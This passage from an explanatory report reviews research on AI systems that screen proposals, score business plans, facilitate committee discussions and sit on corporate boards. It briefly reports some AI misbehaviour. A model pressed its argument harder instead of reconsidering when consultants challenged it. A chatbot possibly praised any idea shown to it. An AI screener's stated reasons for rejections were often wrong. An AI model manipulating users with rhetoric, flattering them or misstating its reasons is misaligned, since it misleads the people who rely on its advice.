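*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a large experiment on classification tasks, also casts doubt on written reasons. It found that explanations, however persuasive, did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy over a bare prediction. An exploratory analysis suggested that more persuasive explanations made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

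Expertise may help people resist AI advice, though the evidence is mixed. In a study of skin conditions that Digital Health Insights describes, trained clinicians were much better than other people at resisting AI explanations that contradicted their own judgement. But MIT Solve's staff and affiliates followed GPT-4's rejections about as often as the students did. They counted as experts because of their link to MIT Solve, a looser standard than clinical training.

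Asking the model to defend a rejection could make matters worse. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants in which the model tended to argue harder, instead of reconsidering, when they challenged its analysis. A manager who asks why the forms came fourth may get a more persuasive argument for leaving them out, whether or not that is the right decision.

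### Rejections without a second look

MIT Solve later used an AI tool in its real selection to sort applications into "pass", "fail" and "to review". Staff read only the "to review" group before the next round. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that they rejected 59 to 73 percent of those applications, depending on the challenge.

Staff also audited 80 of the tool's decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed something that people would have failed, an error that reviewers can correct in the next round. In the other two, it had rejected something that people passed. On a second look, staff decided that the tool had been right about one and that the other would not have reached the semi-finals anyway.

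This is a reassuring result from a small check. MIT Solve doesn't say how many of the 80 were rejections. If half were, one wrongful rejection in 40 would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 13 percent. MIT Solve also found that applications with higher AI scores got higher marks from reviewers in the next round, but this finding covers only the applications that reached that round.

The tool's reasons were less reliable than its decisions. Staff judged at least one of its stated reasons wrong in 53 percent of the applications that both the tool and people rejected. The most common mistakes concerned how well the idea fitted the challenge and how it used technology. An applicant who relied on these reasons might change the wrong part of their application.

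As a tool improves, checking its rejections becomes harder to justify. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to reread a rejected proposal. If one rejection in ten is wrong, staff will find a good proposal every two and a half hours on average, but if one in a hundred is wrong, it will take them 25 hours. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research with the same logic, in which people must be paid much more to keep checking consistently as errors become rarer. An institution can therefore have good reasons to stop checking, even though most of the few good proposals it loses may be unusual ones.

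### Investors, reviewers and AI judges

The main argument for letting AI rank options is that people are inconsistent judges too. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) made an early case for it in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, using 138 business plans from a start-up competition at a business school. A pool of 137 venture capitalists and angel investors had scored the plans, with three to five judges per plan. The researchers had GPT-3.5 score each plan three times on the judges' ten criteria and averaged the results.

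GPT-3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' average. On a related measure of agreement, the model and the judges' average scored 0.51, while individual judges scored only 0.25 with each other. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because an average of several judges is less noisy than one judge's scores and so easier to match. If individual judges agree at 0.25, one judge should have a correlation of about 0.38 with the average of four others, which is still lower than GPT-3.5's 0.52.

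The model agreed with the judges most on financials (0.57) and least on innovation (0.21). A model that recognises sound accounts more reliably than new ideas would tend to produce a conventional shortlist. But the judges may have disagreed most with each other about innovation, which would make their average hard for any model to match. The study doesn't show whether the model or the judges better predicted which companies would succeed.

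GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and later evidence is more favourable to AI evaluation. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of academic articles with expert reviews that were well paid and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. The AAAI-26 conference had already added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

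King and Worthington also cite two smaller comparisons from 2026 that point in opposite directions. Editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews came from AI, rated those higher on five of seven criteria. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, however, the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. Reviewing an article is also a different task from choosing a shortlist, because an excellent critique of each option doesn't settle which ones to drop. Whether models can recognise novelty is still under study. Ai2, a research institute, released a set of tests for it in October 2026, as Wiggers (2026) explains in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*

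People can lose options by ignoring an AI that judges better than they do. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) describes research by Purdue University economist Alex Moehring in which fact-checkers gave too little weight to confident AI predictions and did worse than the AI alone.

### When consistent scoring rescues an option

Consistent scoring helps most when people would have dismissed an option for reasons unrelated to its merit. When judges agree as little as the investors did, whether a plan is chosen depends heavily on who reads it. At MIT Solve, unaided screeners rejected 22 percent of the proposals that GPT-4 favoured, but only 12 percent when they saw its recommendation to pass them. Scoring could also have led the Wisconsin committee to consider the investment proposals it dismissed as impractical.

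Asking an AI to rank options helps a good option survive only if the criteria reward whatever makes it good. The staff of the London airport inquiry made their first cut mainly on three measurable considerations, and an AI adviser using the same three would have made much the same cut faster. Dropping the evidence column would keep the hospital's forms option from being cut, but rescoring it more consistently on all three criteria would not.

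Consistency is also a drawback when many institutions use the same model. Suppose a good but unusual proposal goes to five funders, and each funder's reader has a 40 percent chance of rejecting it. If the readers judge independently, all five will reject it about 1 percent of the time. If the funders all rely on one model with the same criteria and the same 40 percent chance of rejecting the proposal, all five will reject it 40 percent of the time.

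## AI in committee discussion

The hospital's board meets to choose between buying vendor A's records system, hiring clerks and scrapping half the compulsory forms. All three options are in the board papers, but only the records manager knows that the regulator stopped requiring most of the forms last year. If the manager doesn't mention it, the board may dismiss the forms option as illegal and spend the meeting on the other two.

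Groups often fail to consider options that their members already know about. Members talk mostly about what everyone knows, settle early on a favourite and defer to colleagues with more status. An AI adviser can now join the meeting and try to counter these habits by summarising the discussion, prompting quiet members or arguing against the favourite.

### A hidden profile with three candidates

Psychologists use tasks called hidden profiles to test whether groups pool what their members know. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which three people choose a professor. Each candidate has ten ratings, and the best candidate is the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members see the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member sees two more that the others don't. The table shows where the candidates are exceptional.

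| Who knows | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Citations | Publications | Editorial work, conferences |
| Member 1 only | Mentorship, teaching | – | – |
| Member 2 only | – | Funding, interdisciplinary work | – |
| Member 3 only | Collaborations | – | Research coverage |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A is the best, but the ratings that everyone can see favour C. When each member adds their own private ratings to the shared ones, member 1 counts three ratings for A, member 2 counts three for B and member 3 counts three for C. If they voted now, each candidate would get one vote.

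Now member 1 mentions A's mentorship and teaching. Member 3, who already knew about A's collaborations, counts four facts for A and three for C, and switches to A. Member 2 counts three each for A and B, and stays undecided until member 3 mentions the collaborations. After sharing these three private facts, all the members favor A.

The same group can easily go wrong. Suppose members 1 and 2 share everything, but member 3 mentions only the fact that supports C, member 3's initial preference. Members 1 and 2 now count three facts in favor of each candidate, because member 3 hasn't shared the one that would settle the matter.

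### Why private facts stay private

Private facts would come up less often than shared ones even if nobody held anything back. Suppose each member of a three-person committee has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows will come up 40 percent of the time, while a fact that all three know will come up 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³).

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (2025), Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues filmed teams of students choosing a pilot from four candidates. Teams without AI mentioned 58 percent of the facts everyone had and 39 percent of the private ones. This gap is smaller than the one in the calculation, so it could arise without any preference for familiar facts.

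A fact that only one member knows may have little influence even when that member mentions it, because nobody else can confirm it. Groups also tend to compare preferences instead of facts, looking for the candidate with the most support. Of the 25 teams without AI, 23 chose a candidate whom at least one member had preferred before the discussion. Only seven teams chose the best candidate, and in six of those a member had preferred that candidate from the start. An option that nobody favours before the discussion therefore has little chance of being chosen, even if it is the best one.

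### Assigned and sincere dissenters

The traditional remedy is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the option a group is leaning towards. Researchers including Charles Schwenk tested the idea in the 1980s. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, summarise this work as showing that devil's advocates lead groups to re-examine their views more often and make better decisions.

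Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in 2001, and Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2002, compared assigned devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites both studies for the view that assigned advocacy lacks authenticity and can make the group less accepting of the advocate. Chiang and colleagues likewise report that dissent is most powerful when the dissenters believe what they are saying, and that this effect is hard to reproduce through role-playing.

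One possible reason for the difference is that, as in a hidden profile, a sincere dissenter may know something the rest of the board doesn't. A doctor may want to scrap the forms because of how long one takes to fill in, while a finance director who has to argue for them as an exercise may have only the board papers to work from. The finance director can also drop the argument after the exercise, and colleagues know that the director doesn't have to win it.

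An AI can play devil's advocate so that no committee member has to. But its disagreement is just as contrived as a colleague's would be, because someone told it to disagree, and it usually has no information that the committee lacks.

Chiang and colleagues ran an early test of a chatbot as devil's advocate with 120 small groups. The groups judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, aided by a separate AI model's prediction. The chatbot, based on GPT-3.5, argued against the majority's first opinion in some groups and against the AI model's prediction in others. It either raised its objections once at the start or kept responding throughout the discussion.

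A chatbot that argued against the majority, as a devil's advocate normally does, had no significant effect on how well groups used the AI model's prediction. Groups were more accurate when the chatbot kept arguing against the model instead, by about 7 percentage points assuming they are usually right 60 percent of the time. This result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the researchers compared four kinds of advocate. Members of these groups also gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings in the experiment.

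### Summaries, nudges and counterarguments

Córdova and colleagues gave their hiring task to 138 groups of three strangers, who discussed it in a text chat. A third of the groups had no AI. In another third, each member had an AI facilitator whose messages nobody else could see. In the rest, one AI facilitator wrote to the whole group.

The facilitator could send a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's-advocate message arguing for a rival candidate. After new messages arrived, one copy of GPT-5 scored how helpful each would be from 0 to 100. If the best score was above 70, a second copy wrote the message. The facilitator had access only to the candidate ratings that members had mentioned, so it couldn't simply give the answer.

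Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) voted unanimously for the best candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) with each of the two kinds of AI facilitator. When the two AI conditions are combined, the results are consistent with a gain of 7 to 41 percentage points.

Private and shared facilitators seem to have changed the discussions in different ways. Groups with private facilitators repeated the public ratings about half as often as unaided groups that sent as many messages and covered as many ratings. Groups with a shared facilitator brought up more of the six private ratings for candidate A, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7. Because every facilitator could send all three kinds of message, the experiment can't show which kind helped.

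The facilitators also had information that an AI adviser in a real meeting might lack. Their instructions listed which ratings each member held privately, such as mentorship and teaching for member 1, but not the ratings themselves. A hospital's AI adviser could guess from job titles that the finance director knows about budgets, but it would have less reason to ask the records manager about a change in the law.

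### Better agreement or more of it?

Groups with AI facilitation also sent nearly 60 percent more messages agreeing with a choice, after allowing for how much they talked. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A, so a facilitator could raise the share of correct groups by helping them judge the candidates better or just by helping them agree. The study's odds ratios for unanimous votes imply the following counts.

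| Outcome | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Most of the gain in correct consensus came from groups agreeing more often. Half of the unaided groups were unanimous, compared with 82 percent of the groups with AI, but unanimous groups were right about equally often in all three conditions. If the groups with AI had been right in 65 percent of their unanimous votes, the share of groups reaching a correct consensus would still have risen to 53 percent.

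The AI facilitators did more than push groups to agree on any candidate. With private facilitation, 14 more groups were unanimous and 11 more were correct than with no AI. With shared facilitation, the figures were 15 and 11. If the extra unanimous groups had chosen a candidate at random, only about five would have been right.

A committee that decides by majority would probably gain less. Suppose two of the three members voted for A in 40 percent of the split groups. Under majority rule, 53 percent of the unaided groups and 64 percent of the groups with AI would then have chosen A, a gain of 11 points instead of 24.

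It is also unclear why the members agreed. Córdova and colleagues worked out which candidate each member should have preferred, given the ratings that member had seen by the end. All three members had enough information to prefer A in 15 unaided groups, 12 groups with private AI and 19 with shared AI. Among the remaining groups, 6 of 31 unaided groups still voted unanimously for A, compared with 16 of 34 with private AI and 13 of 27 with shared AI. Most of the extra correct decisions with AI therefore came from groups in which at least one member voted for A without having seen enough evidence to prefer it.

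Those members may have sensibly trusted a colleague with a better case, or they may just have gone along with the others. The payment gave them a reason to go along. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus only if all three chose the best candidate, so a member with doubts gained nothing by voting against the other two.

A split vote can be useful to an institution because it records that someone took the losing option seriously. If two board members vote for the records system and one votes for fewer forms, the minutes show that the forms option had support. The AI cut split votes by more than half. Unanimous votes for the wrong candidate rose slightly, although that increase could easily be due to chance.

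### When everyone starts out wrong

In the hiring task, one member favours the best candidate from the start. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem, in which no member initially favours the best option. They asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. If a good fact counts as 1 and a bad one as −1, all the facts together give Eldoron a score of 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member had only some of the facts, and every member's set favoured Myloria.

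The researchers randomly assigned groups to get no help, a single written reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, not professionals, who typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o had any facts about the cities. Both had instructions to hear from everyone and keep track of the pros and cons.

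GPT-4o drew out more information than any of the alternatives. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups, without sending more messages. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39 percent of unaided groups. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25 percent of theirs. The facts mentioned in groups with GPT-4o were also spread somewhat more evenly across the three cities, which suggests that these groups seriously considered more of their options.

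Groups with GPT-4o did not choose better. Of these groups, 23 percent chose Eldoron, compared with 30 percent of those with a human facilitator and 31 percent of the unaided groups. These differences could be due to chance. The results are consistent with GPT-4o lowering the rate by as much as 23 percentage points or raising it by as much as 6, compared with no help, so a gain as large as the one in the hiring experiment is unlikely here.

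Unaided groups often mentioned enough facts to reach the right answer, Eldoron. If groups had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 60 percent of unaided groups and 63 percent of groups with GPT-4o would have chosen it. Facts about Myloria, the early favourite, were more strongly linked to the final choice than facts about the other cities. Mentioning an option's merits is therefore not enough to make people weigh them fairly.

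Several differences could explain why AI facilitation succeeded in one experiment and not in the other. GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds whether or not the group needed one, and its instructions did not include arguing against the favourite. GPT-5 chose when to send messages and could argue for a rival. Alsobay and colleagues also counted whichever city most members reported as the group's choice, so making a split vote unanimous could not improve their results. If the gain in the hiring experiment came mostly from agreement, this difference in scoring may matter as much as the facilitator's design.

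An AI adviser can also join the discussion as a member with its own facts. Zercher and colleagues tested this in their pilot task with a chatbot called Alex, based on GPT-3.5. When Alex had all the facts about the candidates, 68 percent of teams chose the best one, compared with 28 percent of teams without AI. When Alex replaced a third human member and had only that person's facts, 29 percent did, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

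When Alex had all the facts, it could recommend the best candidate, and most teams accepted the recommendation. When it had only a third member's share of the facts, it recommended the wrong candidate. Teams questioned this version more and trusted it less, perhaps because nobody could confirm the facts that only Alex had. Eight of these teams chose correctly, and each had a member who already preferred the best candidate.

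A hospital could get closer to the first version by giving its AI adviser every document on each option before the meeting. The adviser would still lack facts that nobody has written down, such as what the regulator told the records manager by phone.

### Dividing money between charities

Many committee decisions have no correct answer, so a facilitator can affect the result without making it measurably better or worse. Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied such a decision in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026). In two experiments with 879 people, groups of three discussed how to divide money between three charities. Each group did this three times, with different charities each time. Their choices determined how the researchers split a real $7,200 donation, and groups that agreed more had more influence.

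The first experiment compared facilitators based on three companies' models. The second, with 675 people, compared having no facilitator with having one of two facilitators based on Google's Gemini. One mainly summarised the discussion. The other looked for problems, such as people agreeing without giving reasons, and intervened when it found them.

Neither version significantly increased agreement, possibly because there was little room for improvement. In the first round, the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after the discussion. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, half of the unaided groups had ended in a split vote.

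The facilitators did change where some of the money went. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when Gemini looked for problems, and 3.8 points less when it summarised, than when there was no facilitator. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances to find a difference. But both p-values were below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after correcting for 18 tests.

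The researchers suggest, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators caused the shift by restating members' proposals. If one person suggests giving a charity only 10 percent and the facilitator's summary repeats the figure, the others may start from 10 percent in their own proposals. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by varying what the facilitator repeated.

Repetition could also help keep an option under consideration. If one board member suggests scrapping the forms and nobody responds, an AI summary that includes the suggestion gives the board another chance to consider it. Members should therefore check the summary for omissions before they go on, as they would check the minutes.

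Most participants preferred having a facilitator, and many of them said it had made the discussion more inclusive. But participation was no more equal with one. The variance in the number of messages per member was 2.2 without a facilitator, and 2.1 and 2.4 with the two versions of Gemini. Members also sent slightly fewer messages in total with a facilitator, 14 per discussion instead of 15.

Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion, which may be too strong. A quiet member whose one suggestion appears in the summary may have good reason to feel included, and a count of messages would not measure that. But an institution can't rely on members' impressions to judge whether an AI facilitator has given everyone a say. A bad impression doesn't prove failure either, since the groups that did best in Chiang's experiment thought they had worked together worst.

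### Junior members

A board member may also keep quiet because disagreeing is risky. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) created this situation with 24 groups in South Korea. In each group, three people played seniors and one played a junior, whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. The groups decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire. Each decision had a safe option, a bold one and an unattractive compromise, and the instructions steered the seniors towards the safe option and the junior towards the bold one.

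Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, a system based on GPT-4o raised counterarguments of its own. In the other half, the junior could also send the system private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know that the system could do this.

The groups' decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time and changed little when the AI dissented. Three seniors would often outvote one junior even if all four had equal rank, so the experiment can't separate the effect of status from the effect of numbers.

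Juniors were more satisfied with the result when the AI raised counterarguments of its own. When it relayed their messages, they felt less safe disagreeing than they did without AI (an average rating of 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3), though only 12 juniors used the relay. One senior said of the messages, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Interviews suggest that juniors felt less safe because they then saw the group dismiss their views.

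The relay hid who had spoken, but it also hid that anyone in the room held the view, so sincere dissent looked like the work of an assigned devil's advocate. The seniors might have paid more attention if they had been told that some messages came from a person, but with only one junior in the group, they would have guessed who it was. A larger committee that collects views from everyone could protect its members' anonymity better.

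### Choosing among supplied options

The main limit of these experiments is that the researchers supplied the options. Alsobay and colleagues describe a hidden profile as a choice between "several predefined options". No group could advertise the professorship again, propose a fourth city or give its money to a charity that wasn't listed. The experiments test whether a group weighs the given options well. They can show whether AI facilitation leads a group to consider more of these options, but not whether it helps the group find new ones.

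An AI facilitator that works well on supplied options could make new ones harder to find. In the hiring experiment, the summary template had one line for each of the three candidates, and the devil's advocate was instructed to pick another candidate who could rival the favourite. Both instructions make sense when there are exactly three candidates. If the hospital's board used them, a remark that pointed to a fourth option would have no line in the summary, and the devil's advocate would argue only for options already on the list.

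Brainstorming experiments come closer to testing whether AI helps groups find options. Córdova and colleagues cite work by Rayan and colleagues in which prompts from a language model during group discussions increased the variety of topics in the groups' ideas. The same research found that badly timed prompts disrupted people. The increase in variety does not show whether a group would have taken the unusual ideas seriously when choosing.

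The groups also differed from most committees. Their members had not worked together before and would not continue as a team, and all except the pilot-selection teams typed their messages. Typing avoids production blocking, which occurs in spoken meetings because people have to wait their turn to speak. A hospital board, by contrast, has an agenda, a chair and old disagreements, and its members will have to deal with the consequences of their decision.

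A hidden profile could leave an option off the list and divide the facts that suggest it among the group's members. Suppose the board's papers list three options: the records system, clerks and fewer forms. One doctor knows that a single discharge form accounts for half of the typing. The records manager knows that the regulator will accept a one-page version, and the head of IT knows that the old software could fill in most of that page automatically. Together, these facts suggest a fourth option, to redesign that form and change nothing else. Researchers could then count how many groups propose it, with and without an AI facilitator, and how many go on to compare it with the other three.

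## Evidence from firms and boards

The researchers supplied the options in the committee experiments, but companies have to find their own. A few have let researchers or consultants watch them do this with AI. The largest of these studies took place at Procter & Gamble, the household goods company.

### A product workshop at Procter & Gamble

For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) ran one-day online workshops for the company's staff between May and July 2024. The journal version covers 791 people from research and development (R&D) and commercial jobs. They worked on problems that their own business units were already trying to solve, such as how to get people to try a type of product they had never used.

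The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side. Everyone listed five ideas, picked one and developed it into a written proposal, knowing that the best proposals would go to the head of their unit. Twenty-two business and engineering students and recent graduates rated the proposals without knowing which had involved AI. About three of them scored each proposal from 1 to 10.

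| | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations above people alone without AI | Share rated in the top tenth | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 381 |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% | 412 |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% | 886 |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% | 925 |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. If scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, a solo proposal written with AI would outscore one written without it about 60 percent of the time. Pairs also scored higher with AI than without it, but that difference could be due to chance, as could their larger share of top proposals.

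The length of the proposals written with AI probably does not explain their higher ratings, because longer proposals did not get higher ratings among people without AI, and the five initial ideas were also better on average when people had AI. Four of the researchers worked for Procter & Gamble, which also gave money to the Harvard institute involved, but the random assignment and blind rating make it unlikely that these ties produced the result.

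Everyone had to list exactly five ideas and then choose one, so the experiment can't show whether AI lengthens a list of options. Pairs without AI chose their highest-rated idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for people with AI, alone or in pairs. Choosing at random would pick the highest-rated idea 20 percent of the time. With groups of this size, the true gap between pairs without AI and people with AI could be anywhere from about 2 to 24 percentage points.

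Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have praised whatever people showed it, or that people are worse at judging ideas they did not come up with themselves. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average, because people had better ideas to choose from. A company that uses AI to list options may therefore gain more from choosing carefully among them than from asking for more.

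### Proposals outside a person's specialism

Specialists tend to search within their own speciality, which is one reason Alexander gave for short lists of options. The workshop tested whether AI weakens this habit. Raters placed each proposal on a seven-point scale from commercial to technical. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical, and quality ratings did not depend on where a proposal fell on the scale.

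AI also helped people who rarely work on new products. Those who worked alone with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than similar people without it. Pairing two such people without AI made almost no difference, although the estimate is imprecise. An AI adviser could therefore let more of an institution's staff propose options that others take seriously.

But a wider range of proposals from each specialist doesn't guarantee a wider range for the company. Suppose two chemists and two marketers are asked how to stop customers using too much of a product. Without AI, the chemists suggest a cap that measures the dose and the marketers suggest an advertising campaign. With AI, one chemist might switch to a campaign and one marketer to a cap, so the company still has the same two kinds of option. Or all four might suggest a cap with a campaign to explain it, and the company would have only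 one.

The results for people working alone look more like the first case, since their proposals still ran from commercial to technical. The results for pairs seem closer to the second. Without AI, the pairs' proposals formed two clusters, one technical and one commercial, probably because one partner dominated. With AI, they formed a single cluster in between. The evidence for two clusters is thin, because pairs without AI scored 0.564 on a coefficient where a flat distribution scores 0.556 and higher values suggest two peaks. Pairs with AI scored 0.482.

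### Did the proposals become more alike?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also measured how similar the proposals were, using the cosine distance between their text embeddings. Proposals written with AI were more similar to each other than those written without it. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same problems repeatedly, with no further guidance, its answers were much more similar still. So people using AI had changed what the chatbot gave them, but their proposals were still less varied than those of people working without it.

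The researchers show the loss of diversity in a graph but do not report an average, so readers cannot tell whether it was as large as in the laboratory studies. The journal version mentions the result only in an endnote. Shared wording probably explains some of the loss, because in many proposals more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the chatbot. However, wording explained little of the difference that Terwiesch and colleagues found.

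In the main text, the researchers address the worry about homogenisation with a different measure, the gap in quality between the best and worst of each person's five ideas. They found that this gap was about the same with AI as without it. But the gap can be wide even when all five ideas are the same kind of option, such as discount schemes.

The workshop also ended with proposals, and the researchers did not observe which ones the company developed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether AI changed which options Procter & Gamble's managers compared before deciding.

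### Six human boards and one AI board

In *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (2025), Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues at INSEAD and the Wharton School had six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents discuss the same business case. According to INSEAD's summary, the agents followed standard board procedure and interacted on their own, with a structured memory of the meeting.

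Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The boards worked from the same agenda in a two-hour meeting, and the researchers kept transcripts. Independent human experts and AI assessors then judged every board on eight criteria:

- decision quality
- how practical the decisions were to implement
- collective learning
- directors' participation
- use of facts
- a fair and inclusive process
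- depth of exploration
- the chair's performance

The AI board did better on almost everything. Assessors praised it for citing figures from the papers and for turning decisions into concrete actions. The human directors often seemed not to have read the papers closely. The AI board did worse on the informal and personal side of a meeting, such as building trust.

None of the eight criteria measures how many alternatives a board compared or how much those alternatives differed. Depth of exploration comes closest, but a board can explore a single option in depth. Boards that narrow their options quickly may also score higher on these criteria. Assessors complained that the human boards "hesitated and circled around options" without settling on a strategy. Those boards may have been muddled, or they may have kept several options open for longer. Counting the options in each transcript, and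 recording how long each stayed under discussion, would help to show which.

The comparison shows that AI agents can hold an orderly, well-informed board discussion of one case, but not that AI boards are generally better. If AI boards were no better than human ones, a single AI board would still rank first of seven about 14 percent of the time by chance. Winning on several criteria is weaker additional evidence than it seems, because a board that has read its papers tends to do well on many criteria at once. The researchers tested only one AI board, so they couldn't see how much the result would change if they ran the agents again. A case with less written information might also have suited the humans better.

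Shekshnia told Stern that if management brings the board only one proposal, directors could ask an AI to work out a few more. The experiment did not test this.

### ChatGPT in executive meetings

Stadler and Reeves (2025), in *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, followed a company's real decisions as it made them. For a year from October 2023, they brought ChatGPT into executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian wool shoe maker with revenue of about $85 million. During that time Giesswein decided to outsource all its production, close its Austrian factory and enter the American market.

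Before meetings, they gave ChatGPT the agenda and asked which questions the team should discuss. During meetings, they wrote prompts in response to what the executives said. After meetings, they used it to answer questions the executives had raised, such as how to enter the American market.

A suggestion from an AI adviser doesn't always add an option. Giesswein's factory was underused, so during one meeting the researchers asked ChatGPT what else the company could make from the same material. Its list included woollen blankets, which the executives had already discussed. A count of the suggestions would have made blankets look like a new option. Reconsidering an old idea can still be useful, but it adds to the options under consideration only if the team had dropped it.

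When Stadler and Reeves only entered the agenda or the executives' questions into ChatGPT, the executives found the answers clichéd. The executives found ChatGPT much more useful when an adviser with experience in strategy, but no special knowledge of the firm, guided the conversation. Stadler and Reeves did not test the adviser without ChatGPT, so the adviser may account for much of the improvement.

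ChatGPT's long lists led the executive team to consider options it might otherwise have missed. Stadler and Reeves say the biggest benefit was that the tool interrupted executives who had worked together for decades and could almost finish each other's sentences. But the team also came to treat the lists as complete. Before one announcement, ChatGPT's list of issues to deal with left out the legal ones. The executives might normally have thought of these themselves, but they missed them too and had to find a solution afterwards.

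These observations come from one family firm, and the follow-up interviews were with the two brothers who run it. This evidence can't show whether Giesswein would have kept its factory without ChatGPT. The legal omission is still a useful warning, because a long list of options can make people stop searching, just as an acceptable first option can.

### Other boards

Few boards had gone as far as Giesswein by then. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes conversations in 2024 with more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads, very few of whom used AI in their board work. One Austrian chair asked a language model for scenarios for a proposed acquisition, and these helped the board decide that the deal was too risky. Management has included scenarios in its proposals ever since. A Finnish chair had ChatGPT review the results of a two-day strategy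 retreat. ChatGPT recommended what the board had already decided, which made the board more confident. That added confidence may not have been justified, because a model working from the board's own account of a problem is likely to reach similar conclusions.

An AI adviser can also slow a board down without suggesting anything. IoD New Zealand's *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026) reports a case presented by Brandon Hutcheson, a technology consultant. A European family firm was considering a €140 million plan to automate its two largest plants. For six months the AI only read the firm's records and listened to meetings. It then started showing directors patterns in their discussions but did not recommend or rank options. The board took about twice as long to agree on contested items and sent two recommendations back for more evidence.

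The AI traced much of the opposition to automation to a project that had failed twenty years earlier, which the minutes had mentioned 17 times in a decade. The board approved the plan, but over four years instead of three, after a director from the owning family pointed out that the AI had missed how much the local town depended on the plant. The case suggests that AI can help keep an option from being dismissed because of an old failure. But it is a consultant's account with no comparison group, and directors who know a system is measuring how much they talk may behave differently regardless of what it tells them.

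Directors may also hear about fewer options because the chief executive uses AI. Ferreira and Li (2026) analyse this possibility with a theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*. Chief executives share information with directors partly to get their advice. A chief executive who can get advice privately from an AI has less reason to share, and so could compare five options but show the board only one.

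Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has given an AI a seat on its board. *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025) describes the system, SKAI, as an independent director with voting rights that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI has taken part in at least one meeting, on the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan). *Governance in the Age of AI Leadership* (Huseby) notes that the legal force of SKAI's vote is disputed. If the vote is binding, SKAI helps make the board's decisions as well as advising on them.

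There seems to be no evaluation of how SKAI has affected the options the board considers. If SKAI only votes on what management proposes, it can help reject options but can't add any. Its effect will also be hard to isolate because Kazakhstan is moving to overhaul the fund after a corruption scandal (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*).

### When competitors share an adviser

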